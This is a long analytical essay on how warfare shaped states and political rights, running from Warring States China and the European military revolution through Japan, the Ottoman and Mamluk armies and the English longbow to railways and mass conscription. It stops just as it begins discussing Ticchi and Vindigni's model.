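Hui (2005), in *The Dynamics of State Formation and Transformation*, argues that Chinese rulers still had to bargain. She defines citizenship rights as "recognized enforceable claims on the state" that arise from bargaining over the means of war. By this definition, they appeared in China long before they did in Europe. To get people to fight and die, ambitious rulers conceded land grants and welfare, access to justice, including appeals to higher judges, and freedom of expression. In Hui's account, these gains did not last after Qin conquered its final rival in 221 BCE, because a ruler without competitors had much less reason to make concessions.

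The land grants fit her definition best. Peasants received plots in return for taxes, labour and military service, and a soldier who brought back an enemy head could claim his reward under a public rule. The legal concession fits it less well. Rulers published codes that were supposed to bind them as well as their subjects, and *The Book of Lord Shang* repeatedly urged rulers to follow fixed standards instead of promoting favourites. But subjects' claims under these codes are hard to call enforceable, because the ruler alone made the laws and could cancel the claims, and no court or assembly could stop him.

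Warring States rulers tolerated rival thinkers because they were competing for talented advisers, who could leave for another court, as Shang Yang had done. This freedom of expression had little to do with infantry. The strongest arguments against it came from Qin, the state that eventually conquered all the others. Qin's reformers wanted to keep peasants away from learning and deny scholars any office they had not earned in war.

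Peasants could sometimes leave too. One chapter of *The Book of Lord Shang*, from about 250 BCE, proposes attracting farmers from neighbouring states with land, houses and exemption from service for three generations, which would free Qin's own men to fight. This supports Hui's view that competition between states gave ordinary people some bargaining power. But these farmers were to get better terms because they could stay away rather than because they fought. Pines (2020), in *Uma “Guerra Total”?*, also sees in this chapter the beginnings of a later return from universal conscription to professional armies.

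Hui's timing is open to doubt. Brooks (1998), in *Toward Citizenship in Warring States China*, also finds an early form of citizenship and attributes it mainly to military service. But he dates it to the late fourth century BCE and sees a turn towards autocracy in the third, well before unification. Rulers still needed mass armies then, so the end of competition between states cannot have caused this turn, and the need for soldiers did not prevent it. Many scholars dispute Brooks's dating of several classic texts, on which his chronology relies. These texts are also better evidence of what thinkers demanded than of what peasants received. Followers of the philosopher Mencius were still defending the right to overthrow a tyrant around 250 BCE.

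A passage in the *Mencius* describes how peasant soldiers could punish a government even though they had no legal rights; Brooks cites it on the need for the people's military service. The duke of Zou complained that 33 of his officers had died in a clash with the state of Lu while the common people stood by. Mencius replied that the officers had left the people to starve in a famine while the duke's granaries were full, and that the people had now taken revenge.

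Unification did not end all the gains at once either, since the ranks survived into the early Han dynasty, which began in 202 BCE. The larger change was that emperors came to depend less on ordinary peasants for their survival, as professional soldiers replaced conscripts, and more on local elites. Hui explains that the emperors governed a much bigger territory through magistrates who had so little money and staff that they had to rely on local gentry, clans and militias. This fits her general argument that rulers make concessions to the people they depend on, even if she dates the peasants' losses too late.

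### Why Athenian rowers gained more than Qin's conscripts

Qin needed far more soldiers than Athens needed rowers, so military need alone cannot explain why the Athenians received more in return. The Athenian poor could meet, speak and vote in an assembly, and they sat on the juries that judged the rich. They could use their military importance to change the law without first organising a revolt. Qin's conscripts were scattered across villages and had no comparable body. If one resisted, his squad, neighbours and family had strong reasons to report him.

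Athens also had nothing like Qin's administration. Broadstreet's *Why War Didn’t Make the Chinese State* describes Qin as a world pioneer of centralised bureaucracy, following what the political scientist David Stasavage calls a bureaucratic path of development. A ruler whose officials can find every household does not need an assembly's consent to tax it or conscript its sons. Athens and Qin differed in their popular institutions and their administrative reach, so this comparison can't show which mattered more. Both differences help explain how a state can have a high military participation ratio without democracy, as many modern conscript states did.

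Ownership of the equipment seems to have mattered less than Andreski expected. Hoplites bought their own arms and often lived under oligarchies. Athenian rowers served for pay in ships that the city and its richest men provided, yet they had more political power than almost any other poor men in the ancient world.

Qin's administrative reach had limits too. After 221 BCE the First Emperor sent huge armies to the far north and the far south at the same time, and his son demanded still more taxes and men. The historian Sima Qian writes that the first major revolt, in 209, began among conscripts on their way to a frontier garrison. By 206 the dynasty had fallen. Hui notes that the early Han court blamed the collapse on Qin's ruthless expansion and its demands on the people, though within about seventy years a Han emperor was overspending on distant wars.

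## Gunpowder and the centralised state in Europe

Qin built a centralised state with crossbows and conscripts, so gunpowder is not necessary for one. But in Europe, kings gained more control over armies, taxes and law during the same centuries in which guns transformed war, and many historians have linked the two developments. They usually argue that cannon could knock down castles, so lords could no longer defy a king from behind their walls. Engineers responded with a new kind of fortress, which took large armies of trained infantry to attack or defend. On this account, only rulers with steady taxes and good credit could pay for these fortresses and armies, and lords who could not pay could no longer fight independently.

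This is one version of the military revolution, the thesis that changes in early modern warfare, many tied to gunpowder, transformed European states. Its best-known supporters disagree about what drove the change. The historian Michael Roberts, who introduced the thesis in a 1955 lecture, emphasised drill. Geoffrey Parker emphasised fortresses, and the economic historian Richard Bean emphasised the advantage that cannon and mass infantry gave to large states. The sociologist Charles Tilly cared less about particular weapons. He thought the rising cost of war forced rulers to set up offices to collect taxes, and that these offices grew into modern states without anyone planning it.

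### From cannon to taxes

Europeans had cannon for about a century before they could rely on them to break a castle's walls. Rogers (1993), in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years’ War*, describes an English siege of Berwick in 1333 in which guns smashed houses and churches, but the defenders held out until their food ran short. Between 1400 and 1430, gunsmiths lengthened the barrels of their largest guns from little more than the width of the ball to at least three times that. The exploding powder then pushed the ball for longer, so it flew faster and hit harder. Powder-makers learned to form gunpowder into grains that burned more quickly, and a new smelting method made iron cheaper. The port of Harfleur held out against the English for over three months in 1440 but surrendered to the French in 1449 after 17 days of bombardment. In 1451 French guns brought down the walls of Blaye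 in five days.

Large states gained most from these guns because they could afford more of them. By 1442 the French government was spending more than twice as much on artillery as on bows, arrows and lances. Rogers describes a cycle in which kings used guns to take control of outlying regions, taxed those regions, and spent the revenue on more guns. He cites Bean's estimate that western European governments' real tax revenue per head doubled between 1450 and 1500. This increase is consistent with the cycle but does not show that guns caused it.

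Italian engineers gradually responded to cannon by replacing high, thin walls with low, thick ones and adding angled bastions, from which defenders could fire along every stretch of wall. Parker (1976), in *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660*, argues that attackers could no longer batter and storm a town fortified in this style, known as the *trace italienne*. They had to surround it and starve it out, which took so many men that armies began to grow in the 1530s. Murray, in *Thoughts on RMAs and the Rise of the West*, puts besieging armies at 40,000 men or more, plus others to keep relief forces away. Sieges also lasted a long time, and *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective* emphasises that rulers had to keep these armies together for longer.

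Roberts had given a different reason for the growth of armies. In the 1590s Maurice of Nassau, who commanded the Dutch army, began training musketeers to fire in turn, with the front rank shooting and then moving to the back to reload. Roberts argued that it made no sense to train men this thoroughly and dismiss them each autumn, so rulers began to keep them all year. Better soldiers also made more ambitious campaigns possible, which required more men. But armies were already large before Maurice's reforms. Parker points out that the emperor Charles V had 55,000 men at the siege of Metz in 1552, before Maurice was born, and that Spain's army in the Low Countries numbered 86,000 in 1574, when Maurice was six. Spain was also already training recruits in garrisons before sending them to the front, and in 1634 its infantry routed the Swedish army that Roberts had treated as the model of the new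 warfare.

New military technology did not always favour kings. After 1572 the well-defended towns of Holland and Zeeland held out against Spain, the strongest military power in Europe. French nobles also kept fighting the crown long after it had the best artillery. In the religious wars that began in 1562, the rival factions hired German and Swiss troops. In the Fronde, a series of revolts between 1648 and 1653, great nobles again led armies against the government. Their castles no longer protected them, but anyone who could raise enough money could still field an army.

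### The French army on paper and in the field

Official figures for early modern armies often include soldiers who did not exist. The European Fiscal Military System project's *Counting Soldiers* explains that officers passed off their servants as soldiers at inspections or borrowed men from other units, and that several armies let officers draw pay for a fixed number of vacancies. Disease and other losses could then shrink an army by up to two-thirds by the end of a campaign.

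This matters a great deal for France, the usual example of rapid growth. Parker's figures for the French army rise from 40,000 men in the 1470s to 50,000 in the 1550s, 80,000 in the 1590s, 150,000 in the 1630s and 400,000 in the 1700s. The historian David Parrott found far fewer men in the field in the 1630s. The *Online Appendix for Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage) reports his estimates as about 74,000 at the start of the 1635 campaign, 80,000 to 95,000 at the peak in 1636, and 60,000 to 70,000 early in 1637. Rowlands (2010), in the *General introduction* to a book on Louis XIV's army, puts its size in 1693 at over 400,000 men on paper and about 320,000 in reality.

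On these lower figures, the French army still grew about eightfold between the 1470s and 1693. It took about 160 years to double, then more than tripled in the next 57. Most of the growth therefore came more than two centuries after cannon began to break castles, and more than a century after the new fortresses appeared. Guns and fortresses may have been necessary for this growth, but something else must explain its timing.

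Elsewhere, large armies did not always last. Parker's figures for Spain rise to 300,000 in the 1630s and fall to 50,000 in the 1700s, although the last figure covers only Spain itself. In *Determining Early Modern Army Strength*, Staiano-Daniels (2019) counted Saxony's troops during the Thirty Years' War (1618–48) and found that its army was large only briefly. Saxony paid for the war by traditional means, without building a modern state to do it.

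### Whether strong states came first

In *A Military Revolution?*, Jeremy Black argued that the most important changes came after 1660, and that governments could support much larger armies because they had first reached a settlement with their nobles. The order of events in France supports his argument. The Fronde ended in 1653, and Louis XIV took personal charge of the government in 1661. The army's greatest expansion came after that, when nobles who might once have rebelled were competing for commands in it.

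Rogers replies that Black seriously underestimates the changes of the sixteenth century, though he values Black's work on the later period. Parker had already conceded part of Black's point in 1976, when he noted that armies stopped growing for about four decades before the 1580s because no government had the organisation to raise, pay and supply a larger force. He also found that the main waves of administrative reform, in the 1530s, the 1580s and the late seventeenth century, coincided with the main phases of army growth. This could mean that larger armies led to reform, that reform made larger armies possible, or both. In any case, rulers all over Europe needed soldiers, so that need alone cannot explain why only some of them built an effective administration.

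Rogers also criticises the thesis, but because he thinks it starts too late. He dates the start of the most dramatic changes to the fourteenth century, when common foot soldiers began to defeat mounted knights. In the mid-thirteenth century a knight's horses, arms and armour cost about £32, while a crossbowman in the early fifteenth could equip himself for about a fortieth of that. Cannon then gave attackers the advantage in the fifteenth century, and new fortresses returned it to defenders in the sixteenth. The drill and bureaucracy that Roberts described came last. Rogers therefore sees a series of revolutions, each a response to the one before. In his account, gunpowder still helped unify France and Spain, but infantry armed with pikes and bows had begun to displace the knight without it.

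French sieges became shorter between 1440 and 1451, which is strong evidence against the view of some historians, including Martin van Creveld, that early cannon did not change the balance between attack and defence. Anne Curry, who studies the Hundred Years' War, suspects that specialists keep finding the military revolution in their own period because they can define it however they like. If she is right, it makes more sense to ask what political effect each military change had than to look for the effect of a single revolution.

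Parrott's *The Business of War* (2012) challenges the claim that only a ruler with a strong tax system could field a large army. It shows that rulers in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries relied heavily on private contractors. A colonel would raise a regiment with his own money or on credit, then recover the cost from the ruler and from payments his troops demanded in occupied territory. In 1625 the most famous contractor, the Bohemian nobleman Albrecht von Wallenstein, raised an army for Emperor Ferdinand II that Ferdinand could not have afforded from his own taxes. This arrangement gave the contractor considerable power. By 1634 Ferdinand distrusted Wallenstein so much that he ordered his removal, and officers loyal to the emperor killed him.

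Supporters of the thesis can answer that contractors still had to be paid eventually, and that rulers with better revenue could keep their armies together for longer. Rulers also took more direct control over time. According to the European Fiscal Military System project, most states had standing armies by the 1660s or 1670s, although these were only a core to which they added recruits when war began. Even then, governments kept hiring foreign regiments, and some militias remained partly outside central control until the later eighteenth century. States did centralise armed force, but later and less completely than a story about cannon and castles suggests.

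### When war strengthened states

An obvious difficulty for Tilly's theory is that medieval Europeans fought constantly without building strong central governments. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, try to explain this with a mathematical model. State capacity is a government's ability to raise taxes, keep order and carry out its decisions, and the model is mostly about taxes.

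The model has two rival rulers, each of whom first decides how far to centralise his tax system. To centralise it, he has to crush or buy off local lords, who have been keeping the taxes for themselves. In principle everyone could gain, because a single tax system is better for trade and the ruler could share the proceeds. But there is a commitment problem. The ruler will later gain by breaking a promise to share, so the lords do not believe him and they resist. The more divided the country is, the harder it is for him to overcome them.

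The rulers may then go to war, and the winner takes the revenue of both. If their armies are the same size, a ruler with revenue *R* defeats a rival with revenue *S* with probability

$$\frac{R^{\lambda}}{R^{\lambda}+S^{\lambda}}$$

where λ measures how much money matters in war. Suppose one ruler has twice the revenue of the other. If λ is 0, money makes no difference and he wins half the time. If λ is 1, he wins two times in three, and if λ is 3, eight times in nine. Gennaioli and Voth treat the military revolution as a rise in λ.

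When λ, the importance of money in war, is low, the threat of war discourages rulers from building state capacity, because a fuller treasury gives them more to lose but hardly improves their chance of winning. If two identical rulers are certain to fight and λ equals 1, each builds up only half the revenue he would if peace were guaranteed. As money becomes more important, rulers of united countries start to centralise, because they can do so easily and expect to win. Rulers of divided countries expect to lose whatever they build, so they hold back, and some reduce their efforts further as their rivals grow stronger. The threat of war leads every ruler to build a strong tax system only when money matters a great deal.

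To test whether money became more important, Gennaioli and Voth collected data on 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650, the richer side won less than half the time, and a bigger lead in revenue did not help. After 1650, the richer side won more often than the poorer side, especially if its lead was large. However, only 38 battles from before 1650 had enough data for the main statistical test, compared with 215 from afterwards. The estimated effect of money rose from 0.45 to 0.62, but both estimates are so imprecise that the difference could easily be due to chance.

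Their evidence on taxes is more persuasive. They measured each government's yearly revenue per head in days of an urban worker's wages. In England this rose from 1.5 days in 1500 to 15.5 in 1780, while in the Ottoman Empire it fell from 1.7 to 1.5. They also classed states as cohesive or divided, based on their area, their ethnic or linguistic mix, and how many separate states had existed on their territory in 1300. Before 1650, tax revenue in both kinds of state tended to grow more slowly than average when their neighbours were fighting unusually often. After 1650, revenue in cohesive states in this position tended to grow slightly faster than average, while in divided ones it still grew much more slowly.

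Unlike the simple rule that war builds states, the model can explain this pattern. But the main tax regressions use only 53 observations, and Gennaioli and Voth say they are testing whether the correlations fit their theory, not proving that war caused the changes. Other conditions may matter too. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* notes that war often failed to build states in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. Scholars have proposed that war builds states only where the government is already fairly capable, or where the population is dense enough to make losing territory very damaging.

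Gennaioli and Voth also list early China among the places where frequent war did not produce strong central states, but Qin is a clear counterexample, because it grew powerful by registering and conscripting its peasants. Army size is fixed in Gennaioli and Voth's model, so it cannot represent a state that becomes stronger by mobilising more of its people.

### Absolute kings and parliaments

By the early eighteenth century, French, Prussian, English and Dutch soldiers fought with similar muskets, cannon and drill, so guns alone cannot explain why their governments differed. France and Prussia were absolute monarchies, in which the king could make laws and raise most taxes without the consent of a national assembly, while England and the Dutch Republic had representative governments.

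Tilly's explanation begins with where rulers could find money. The Dutch Republic was a federation dominated by rich trading towns, whose merchants lent to a government they controlled. Prussia had few such towns, so its rulers built an administration to tax a mostly rural population, and kept the nobles' support by leaving them in charge of their peasants. Gennaioli and Voth give the example of Silesia, which Prussia took from Austria after invading in 1740. Prussia replaced private tax collectors there with salaried officials, suppressed the regional assembly and more than doubled the revenue.

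Older institutions also mattered. By 1351 the English Parliament had control of both direct and indirect taxes, so later kings who wanted money for war had to deal with it. France's national assembly, the Estates-General, did not meet between 1614 and 1789. Geography may also have helped England, because an island can rely on its navy, and sailors are of little use for controlling the countryside. In 1780 England had 109,000 men in its navy and 79,000 in its army, while Prussia had 181,000 soldiers and no navy. But the Dutch kept their representative government despite having a land frontier and, in 1700, an army of 90,000.

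Limits on a ruler's power could even make his state stronger. In an extension of their model, Gennaioli and Voth let a ruler create institutions that guarantee local elites a share of tax revenue. This eases the commitment problem, so the elites resist a central tax system less. They cite Mark Dincecco's finding that between 1650 and 1913 governments with such limits taxed more than absolutist or fragmented ones. But an assembly could also be fatal to a state. In Poland, a single deputy could block the decisions of an assembly of nobles. Reforms failed, and the country remained too poor and divided to defend itself. Its neighbours had taken all its territory by 1795.

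### Muskets without votes

Infantry had used firearms for centuries before ordinary men got the vote. Spanish infantry companies were already using the musket, which Orwell called a democratic weapon, in the 1550s. France first gave nearly all men the vote in 1792, but only briefly, and did so again in 1848. The Netherlands followed in 1917 and Britain in 1918. Until the nineteenth century, representative government in England and the Dutch Republic mainly represented landowners and merchants.

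Those were the people whose money rulers needed. A king could replace a musketeer fairly easily by hiring a foreigner or recruiting a labourer who was out of work after the harvest. A class of taxpayers and lenders was much harder to replace, so kings who had to bargain did so with the wealthy. Soldiers were also a small part of the population. The 320,000 men in the French army of 1693 were roughly 1.5 per cent of the country's people, and the state controlled their training and pay.

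A higher military participation ratio would not necessarily have helped them. Prussia's 181,000 soldiers in 1780 were over 3 per cent of its population, about twice the French share, although many were foreigners. Its peasant conscripts gained no vote. Their officers came mostly from the landowning nobility that governed them at home, so military service did little to free them from the nobles' control.

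## Gunpowder in Japan and the Middle East, and the English longbow

Guns and governments developed together in Europe over several centuries, so it is hard to tell which changed the other. Japan offers a clearer test because guns arrived there on a known date. *Guns and Government* (Morillo 1995) compared Europe and Japan and concluded that strong government produced effective infantry, which then adopted guns.

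He argues that a cavalry charge works mainly by frightening some foot soldiers into running, which opens gaps for the riders. Horses refuse to run into a solid mass of men, so infantry that stays together can hold off cavalry with pikes or spears. Each man has to trust that his neighbour will not run, and that trust usually comes from drill. Drilling infantry requires a government that can gather large numbers of men and feed them while they train. Cavalry does not need such a government, since landed families can teach their own sons to ride and fight in small groups.

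### Japan before and after 1543

In 1543 a storm brought Portuguese traders to the island of Tanegashima. According to MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a Japanese government text, the island's lord bought two of their matchlock muskets and ordered a swordsmith to copy them. If guns caused the changes in Japanese warfare and government, those changes should have come after 1543, probably decades later, because muskets did not matter much in battle until the 1560s.

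Morillo found that most of the changes had begun earlier. By the end of a civil war in 1477, the shogun, Japan's military ruler, had lost control of the provinces, and regional warlords called daimyo were fighting over them. The more successful daimyo issued law codes, taxed villages more effectively and gathered their warriors in castle towns, increasingly paying them in rice instead of land. They also recruited villagers who were too poor to own horses. Around 1481 one daimyo advised his successors not to be too fond of famous swords, because a sword worth 10,000 cash cost as much as 100 spears, and 100 men with spears could protect a whole flank.

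Japanese armies grew from a few thousand men in the civil war to 10,000 or more in some single domains by the 1550s. Cannon, which scholars who argue for a European military revolution emphasise, had little influence in Japan. The Japanese did not begin building their first castle designed to resist guns until 1576.

The changes in law, pay and recruitment are better evidence than army size that the change in government came before guns. Morillo concedes that hard figures for the years just after 1477 are scarce, and some of his figures for large armies date from 1559 or later, when guns had arrived but were still uncommon.

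His test is also more informative about the rise of the domains than about the unification of Japan, which three warlords, Oda Nobunaga, Toyotomi Hideyoshi and Tokugawa Ieyasu, achieved between the 1560s and 1600. Muskets were common by then. HistoryNet describes armies built around firepower and reports that Ieyasu wanted guns and gunpowder more than gold. *Gunpowder Empires* (2016) argues that central authorities in much of Asia united large territories whenever they could monopolise the new artillery, and includes Japan as a modified case. But no Japanese ruler had such a monopoly. Morillo describes unification as partly a federation, because by the 1570s the main daimyo had become too strong for any one of them to conquer all the others. Guns may have helped decide which warlord won, but they did not create the domains he had to bargain with.

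### The sword hunt of 1588

Hideyoshi had risen from humble origins through war, and in power he made it harder for others to do the same. In 1588 he forbade villagers to own swords, bows, spears or firearms. He said in his edict that weapons made taxes harder to collect and encouraged uprisings, and he promised that the confiscated swords would become nails and bolts for a great statue of the Buddha. SamuraiWiki's *Sword Hunt* credits this policy with helping the samurai, about 5 per cent of the population, to seize a monopoly on violence.

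However, villagers kept many of their guns. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun*, draws on Japanese historians to reject the popular story, from Noel Perrin's 1979 book, that Japan became almost free of guns. Officials mostly targeted swords, which marked a man as a warrior, and let farmers keep firearms to shoot boars and deer. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. In 1745, the 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns.

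The Tokugawa shoguns governed Japan from 1603 to 1868 without giving villagers any say in national government, even though farmers had more guns than their rulers' soldiers. Orwell's rule would have predicted some popular power. Domains registered the guns, and villages decided who could be trusted with one. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to wipe out any village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water. When about 14,000 villagers in two domains rose against their lords in 1637, the government sent some 120,000 men with cannon and killed almost all of the rebels. Officials in one of the domains confiscated 324 guns from the survivors, but a new lord, who evidently did not think that guns alone would make the villagers dangerous, gave them back in 1639.

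The villagers did have some bargaining power. Enomoto describes an informal agreement under which lords avoided shooting at protesters and protesters fired their guns only as signals. Villagers used these protests to negotiate lower taxes and rarely tried to overthrow anyone. But lords also feared losing their legitimacy, so it is unclear how much of their restraint came from the villagers' guns.

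The shoguns could also safely stop improving their weapons. Morillo points out that the domains survived under Tokugawa rule but no longer fought one another, and that rapid military change ended with the wars. Social mobility also ended, as classes became legal castes.

### Janissaries and Mamluks

The Ottoman sultans, who ruled from Istanbul after 1453, built their infantry from boys their officials took from Christian families in the Balkans. These janissaries converted to Islam, trained as soldiers and lived on the sultan's pay. They legally belonged to him and at first had no estates or powerful relatives, which made them a useful counterweight to the old Turkish nobility. When the sultans wanted infantry with guns, they could order the janissaries to learn to shoot.

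The janissaries had no vote, but they became powerful enough to depose sultans. In 1512 they helped force Bayezid II to abdicate in favour of his son Selim. In 1622 they deposed Osman II, who was planning to replace them, and he was murdered soon afterwards. In 1807 they joined a revolt that overthrew Selim III, who had created a rival army on European lines. Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826, after building up loyal artillery, and only then could he reform the rest of the army.

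The janissaries had this power partly because they were a permanent, organised force close to the palace that the sultan could not easily replace. Their guns cannot fully explain it, since most janissaries carried firearms only by the second half of the sixteenth century, decades after they had helped to remove Bayezid. They used their power to protect their own pay and privileges, not to win rights for other subjects.

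The Mamluks, who ruled Egypt and Syria from 1250 to 1517, also began as slave soldiers. Earlier rulers had bought boys from the steppe and the Caucasus, trained them as mounted archers and freed them. But the Mamluks had taken power for themselves, and most later sultans came from their own ranks, so there was no separate dynasty that could order them to give up the horse and bow.

Selim I, the Ottoman sultan, conquered the Mamluks in two campaigns in 1516 and 1517. *Gunpowder and Firearms in the Mamluk Kingdom* (Ayalon, 1956) attributes the outcome mainly to Ottoman guns and to the Mamluks' reluctance to use their own. The Mamluks had known firearms since the 1360s and accepted cannon for sieges. But a handgun was hard to use on horseback, and a Mamluk who fought on foot with one would lose the horsemanship that justified his rank. Late Mamluk sultans therefore gave handguns to men outside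 the elite, including black slaves. In 1498, when one sultan showed favour to the commander of these gunmen, Mamluk horsemen killed the commander and about fifty of his men and forced the sultan to give up the unit.

If Ayalon is right, the social order determined which weapon the army used, even when the choice endangered the state. But the historian Robert Irwin disputed his account in a 2004 essay, *Gunpowder and Firearms in the Mamluk Sultanate Reconsidered*, arguing that the Mamluks had adopted guns more readily than Ayalon allowed. Irwin also distrusted one of Ayalon's main sources, the writer Ibn Zunbul, whose story of the conquest, with its noble horsemen and cowardly gunmen, reads more like a romance than a chronicle.

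*Mounted Archery and Firearms* raises another problem, that Ayalon never examined how well either weapon worked. A trained archer could shoot several arrows in the time a gunman took to reload, so keeping the bow may have been reasonable. There were also other reasons for the Mamluks' defeat. At Marj Dabiq in 1516, the governor of Aleppo, who was secretly in touch with Selim, led his wing of the army off the field. In 1517 the last sultan, Tumanbay, did gather guns to defend Cairo, but the Ottomans went around them. The killings of 1498 are still good evidence that the Mamluk elite cared who held firearms, but much weaker evidence that this attitude led to its defeat.

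### Why England chose the longbow

At Halidon Hill in 1333, an English army of 8,000 defeated about 15,000 Scots and lost only 14 men, largely thanks to its archers. England kept using the longbow for more than a century, while France and Scotland relied on the crossbow. Allen and Leeson (2015), in *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption*, ask why those two countries did not adopt the longbow.

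They argue that the longbow was dangerous to an insecure ruler. It was cheap and easy to make, but a king who wanted an army of archers had to train large numbers of his subjects, and an ambitious noble could then recruit these men for a rebellion. Crossbows did not require a trained population, so a king could adopt them with less risk. A king choosing between the two weapons therefore had to weigh his safety from foreign enemies against his safety from his own nobles.

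This could lead two sensible kings to choose differently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the longbow raises a king's chance of surviving a foreign war from 60 to 80 per cent, but also raises a rebel noble's chance of success from 20 to 50 per cent. If the chance of a rebellion is one in ten, the king survives both dangers 76 per cent of the time with longbows and 59 per cent with crossbows. If the chance is nine in ten, the figures are 44 and 49 per cent, so the king should keep the crossbow even though it is the worse weapon in a foreign war.

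Allen and Leeson support the theory with evidence on political stability, wealth and the use of missile weapons in different countries and periods. They describe late medieval England as stable enough to take the risk, and France as a country whose territories kept breaking away and returning. The French chronicler Jean Juvénal des Ursins made a similar argument. He claimed that in the 1390s the crown encouraged shooting practice, then restricted it because the archers, if united, would have been stronger than the princes and nobles. But the restriction also covered crossbowmen, which suggests that the crown feared any large body of trained shooters.

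TIFAM's *One Bowman from Every Parish* (2026) describes how, in 1448, Charles VII of France ordered each parish to provide a bowman. By then he had made peace with his most dangerous noble, the duke of Burgundy, so the timing fits the theory. But he was also preparing to drive out the English, which would have been a good reason to want archers even if the theory is wrong.

The weakest part of the argument is its claim that England was stable. Readers commenting on Schneier's *Security Trade-offs in the Longbow vs. Crossbow Decision* (2016), a blog post about the paper, listed many English revolts. Henry III required many of his subjects to own bows in 1252, and rebel barons captured him in 1264. The English deposed Edward II in 1327 and Richard II in 1399, while no French king lost his throne to his own subjects in the fourteenth or fifteenth century. Allen and Leeson could answer that French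 kings kept their thrones partly because they were careful about whom they armed. But then a lack of successful rebellions could be evidence of either stability or instability, which would make the theory hard to test.

English lawmakers also worried surprisingly little about commoners with bows. In 1381 rebels from Kent and Essex entered London and killed the chancellor and the treasurer. Seven years later Parliament banned labourers from carrying swords and daggers, but told them to own bows and practise on Sundays. This is consistent with Allen and Leeson's theory, in which the danger comes from nobles, though it also suggests that Parliament was more concerned about foreign war than another rising.

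The choice of weapon also has simpler explanations. Archers needed years of practice, often from boyhood, while a man could learn to use a crossbow in days or weeks. A country without archers would have had to wait years to train them, but it could replace lost crossbowmen much faster. Crossbows were also well suited to defending walls, which mattered more to the French because they fought much of the Hundred Years' War on their own land. DeVries (1997), in *Catapults are not Atomic Bombs*, questioned whether the longbow was decisive at all. He thought archers killed fewer men than legend suggests and mainly disrupted the enemy's advance so that English soldiers on foot could finish the fight. If so, France and Scotland gave up less by keeping the crossbow, and their choice is less puzzling.

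Three countries are too few to distinguish between these explanations, but the fear that Allen and Leeson describe did exist elsewhere. *The golden age of mercenaries* (Leeson and Piano, 2021) studies Italian city-states that replaced their citizen armies with hired foreigners between the thirteenth and fifteenth centuries. The foreigners were notoriously treacherous, but a foreign company was less likely than a citizen army to belong to a rival faction in the city.

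### Rivalry and investment in guns

A ruler who picks weapons to suit his politics may lose to a neighbour who picks them to win wars. The economic historian Philip Hoffman uses this kind of competition to explain why western Europeans had better guns, fortresses and armed ships than the rest of Eurasia well before 1800. He models war as a tournament in which two rulers compete for a prize, such as territory or glory. Each pays a fixed cost to enter, then decides how much force to buy, and his chance of winning equals his share of the total. If the prize is worth *P* and a unit of force costs the two rulers *c*₁ and *c*₂, the total force they buy is

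$$\frac{P}{c_1+c_2}$$

The cost of military force includes the political difficulty of raising taxes. If the prize is worth 100 and each unit of force costs either ruler 1, the two rulers buy 50 units in total. If taxes are harder to raise in one country, so that its ruler's cost per unit is 2, the total falls to 33 and he wins one time in three. His expected gain, after paying for his force, falls from 25 to 11, so he will stay out of the war if entering it costs more than 11.

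Hoffman adds that armies learn by fighting, so rulers who spend heavily on guns year after year get better guns. European kings fought constantly over rich prizes, could raise large sums, and mostly faced enemies against whom guns were useful. Chinese emperors often had no rival of similar size, and their most dangerous enemies were steppe horsemen, who were hard to hit with early guns. Once Japan was unified, its rulers no longer had a prize to fight over.

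The Ottomans had many rivals but much less tax revenue per head than the leading European states. After the naval battle of Lepanto in 1571, Venetian gunfounders judged the metal in captured Ottoman cannon so poor that they would have to melt it down and add better metal before reusing it. The Ottomans could still threaten Vienna in 1683, but they were importing weapons from western Europe and often relied on European specialists.

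## Mass conscription and the vote

Musketeers won few political rights, perhaps partly because there were so few of them. A mass army enrols a large share of a country's adult men, usually by conscription. Governments could not keep one in the field until the nineteenth century. Between 1914 and 1918, Germany and France each called up about a fifth of their people. Within a few years of that war, much of Europe had given the vote to nearly all men, and many countries had also given it to women. If rulers' need for soldiers ever won ordinary people political power, it most likely did so in this period.

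### Railways and the size of armies

Onorato and colleagues collected figures on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. In wartime, these armies averaged 95,000 men in the seventeenth century, 180,000 in the eighteenth, 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth. Populations grew too, so for three centuries the average share of people under arms stayed a little under 2 per cent. It then doubled to 3.4 per cent in the twentieth century, mostly because of the two world wars.

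Their main explanation is transport. Soldiers could walk to a battlefield, but someone had to carry their food and ammunition, and most armies lived off the surrounding land. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved in one place. Trains could supply millions of men far from home, and the telegraph let generals command them. France made the first major military use of railways in its Italian campaign of 1859.

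To test this, the team compared each country's wartime armies before and after three dates. They detected no change after 1789, the year of the French Revolution, which many scholars consider the origin of the "nation in arms". After 1859, armies were about two million men larger on average, and the share of the population under arms was two percentage points higher. After 1970, roughly when cruise missiles became effective, that share fell by about two percentage points.

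Armies also adopted breech-loading rifles after 1859, but countries with more railway track mobilised more of their people, and the jump after 1859 was no longer statistically significant after controlling for track length. National feeling may have helped as well. Literacy, a rough measure of national feeling, did not predict larger armies by itself, but railways seem to have had more effect where nationalism was stronger. The evidence on missiles is weaker, because great powers fought few wars after 1970 and those that wanted smaller armies may have chosen to buy missiles.

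France's revolutionary government called up the whole nation in 1793, but only briefly, and Napoleon let rich men pay substitutes. Prussia made service universal in 1813, at least on paper. Most other great powers did so only after they had railways: Austria in 1868, Russia in 1874, Italy in 1907 and Britain in 1916. Until then, armies had drawn mainly on peasants and the urban poor, and the middle classes could usually avoid serving.

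Countries did not need a mass army to extend the vote. France gave nearly all its men the vote in 1848, eleven years before it sent an army to Italy by train. A theory that links mass armies to the vote can therefore explain only some extensions of the vote.

### Why soldiers might not trust a promise of money

A government can force men into the army more easily than it can make them fight well. In *War and Endogenous Democracy*, Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) built a mathematical model of how this problem could lead a ruling class to give up power. In the model, a rich minority governs and the poor majority fills the army. The country wins a war only if enough soldiers fight hard, but fighting hard is a burden on them, and their officers catch only some of those who hold back. If the country loses, the enemy permanently takes a share of everyone's income.

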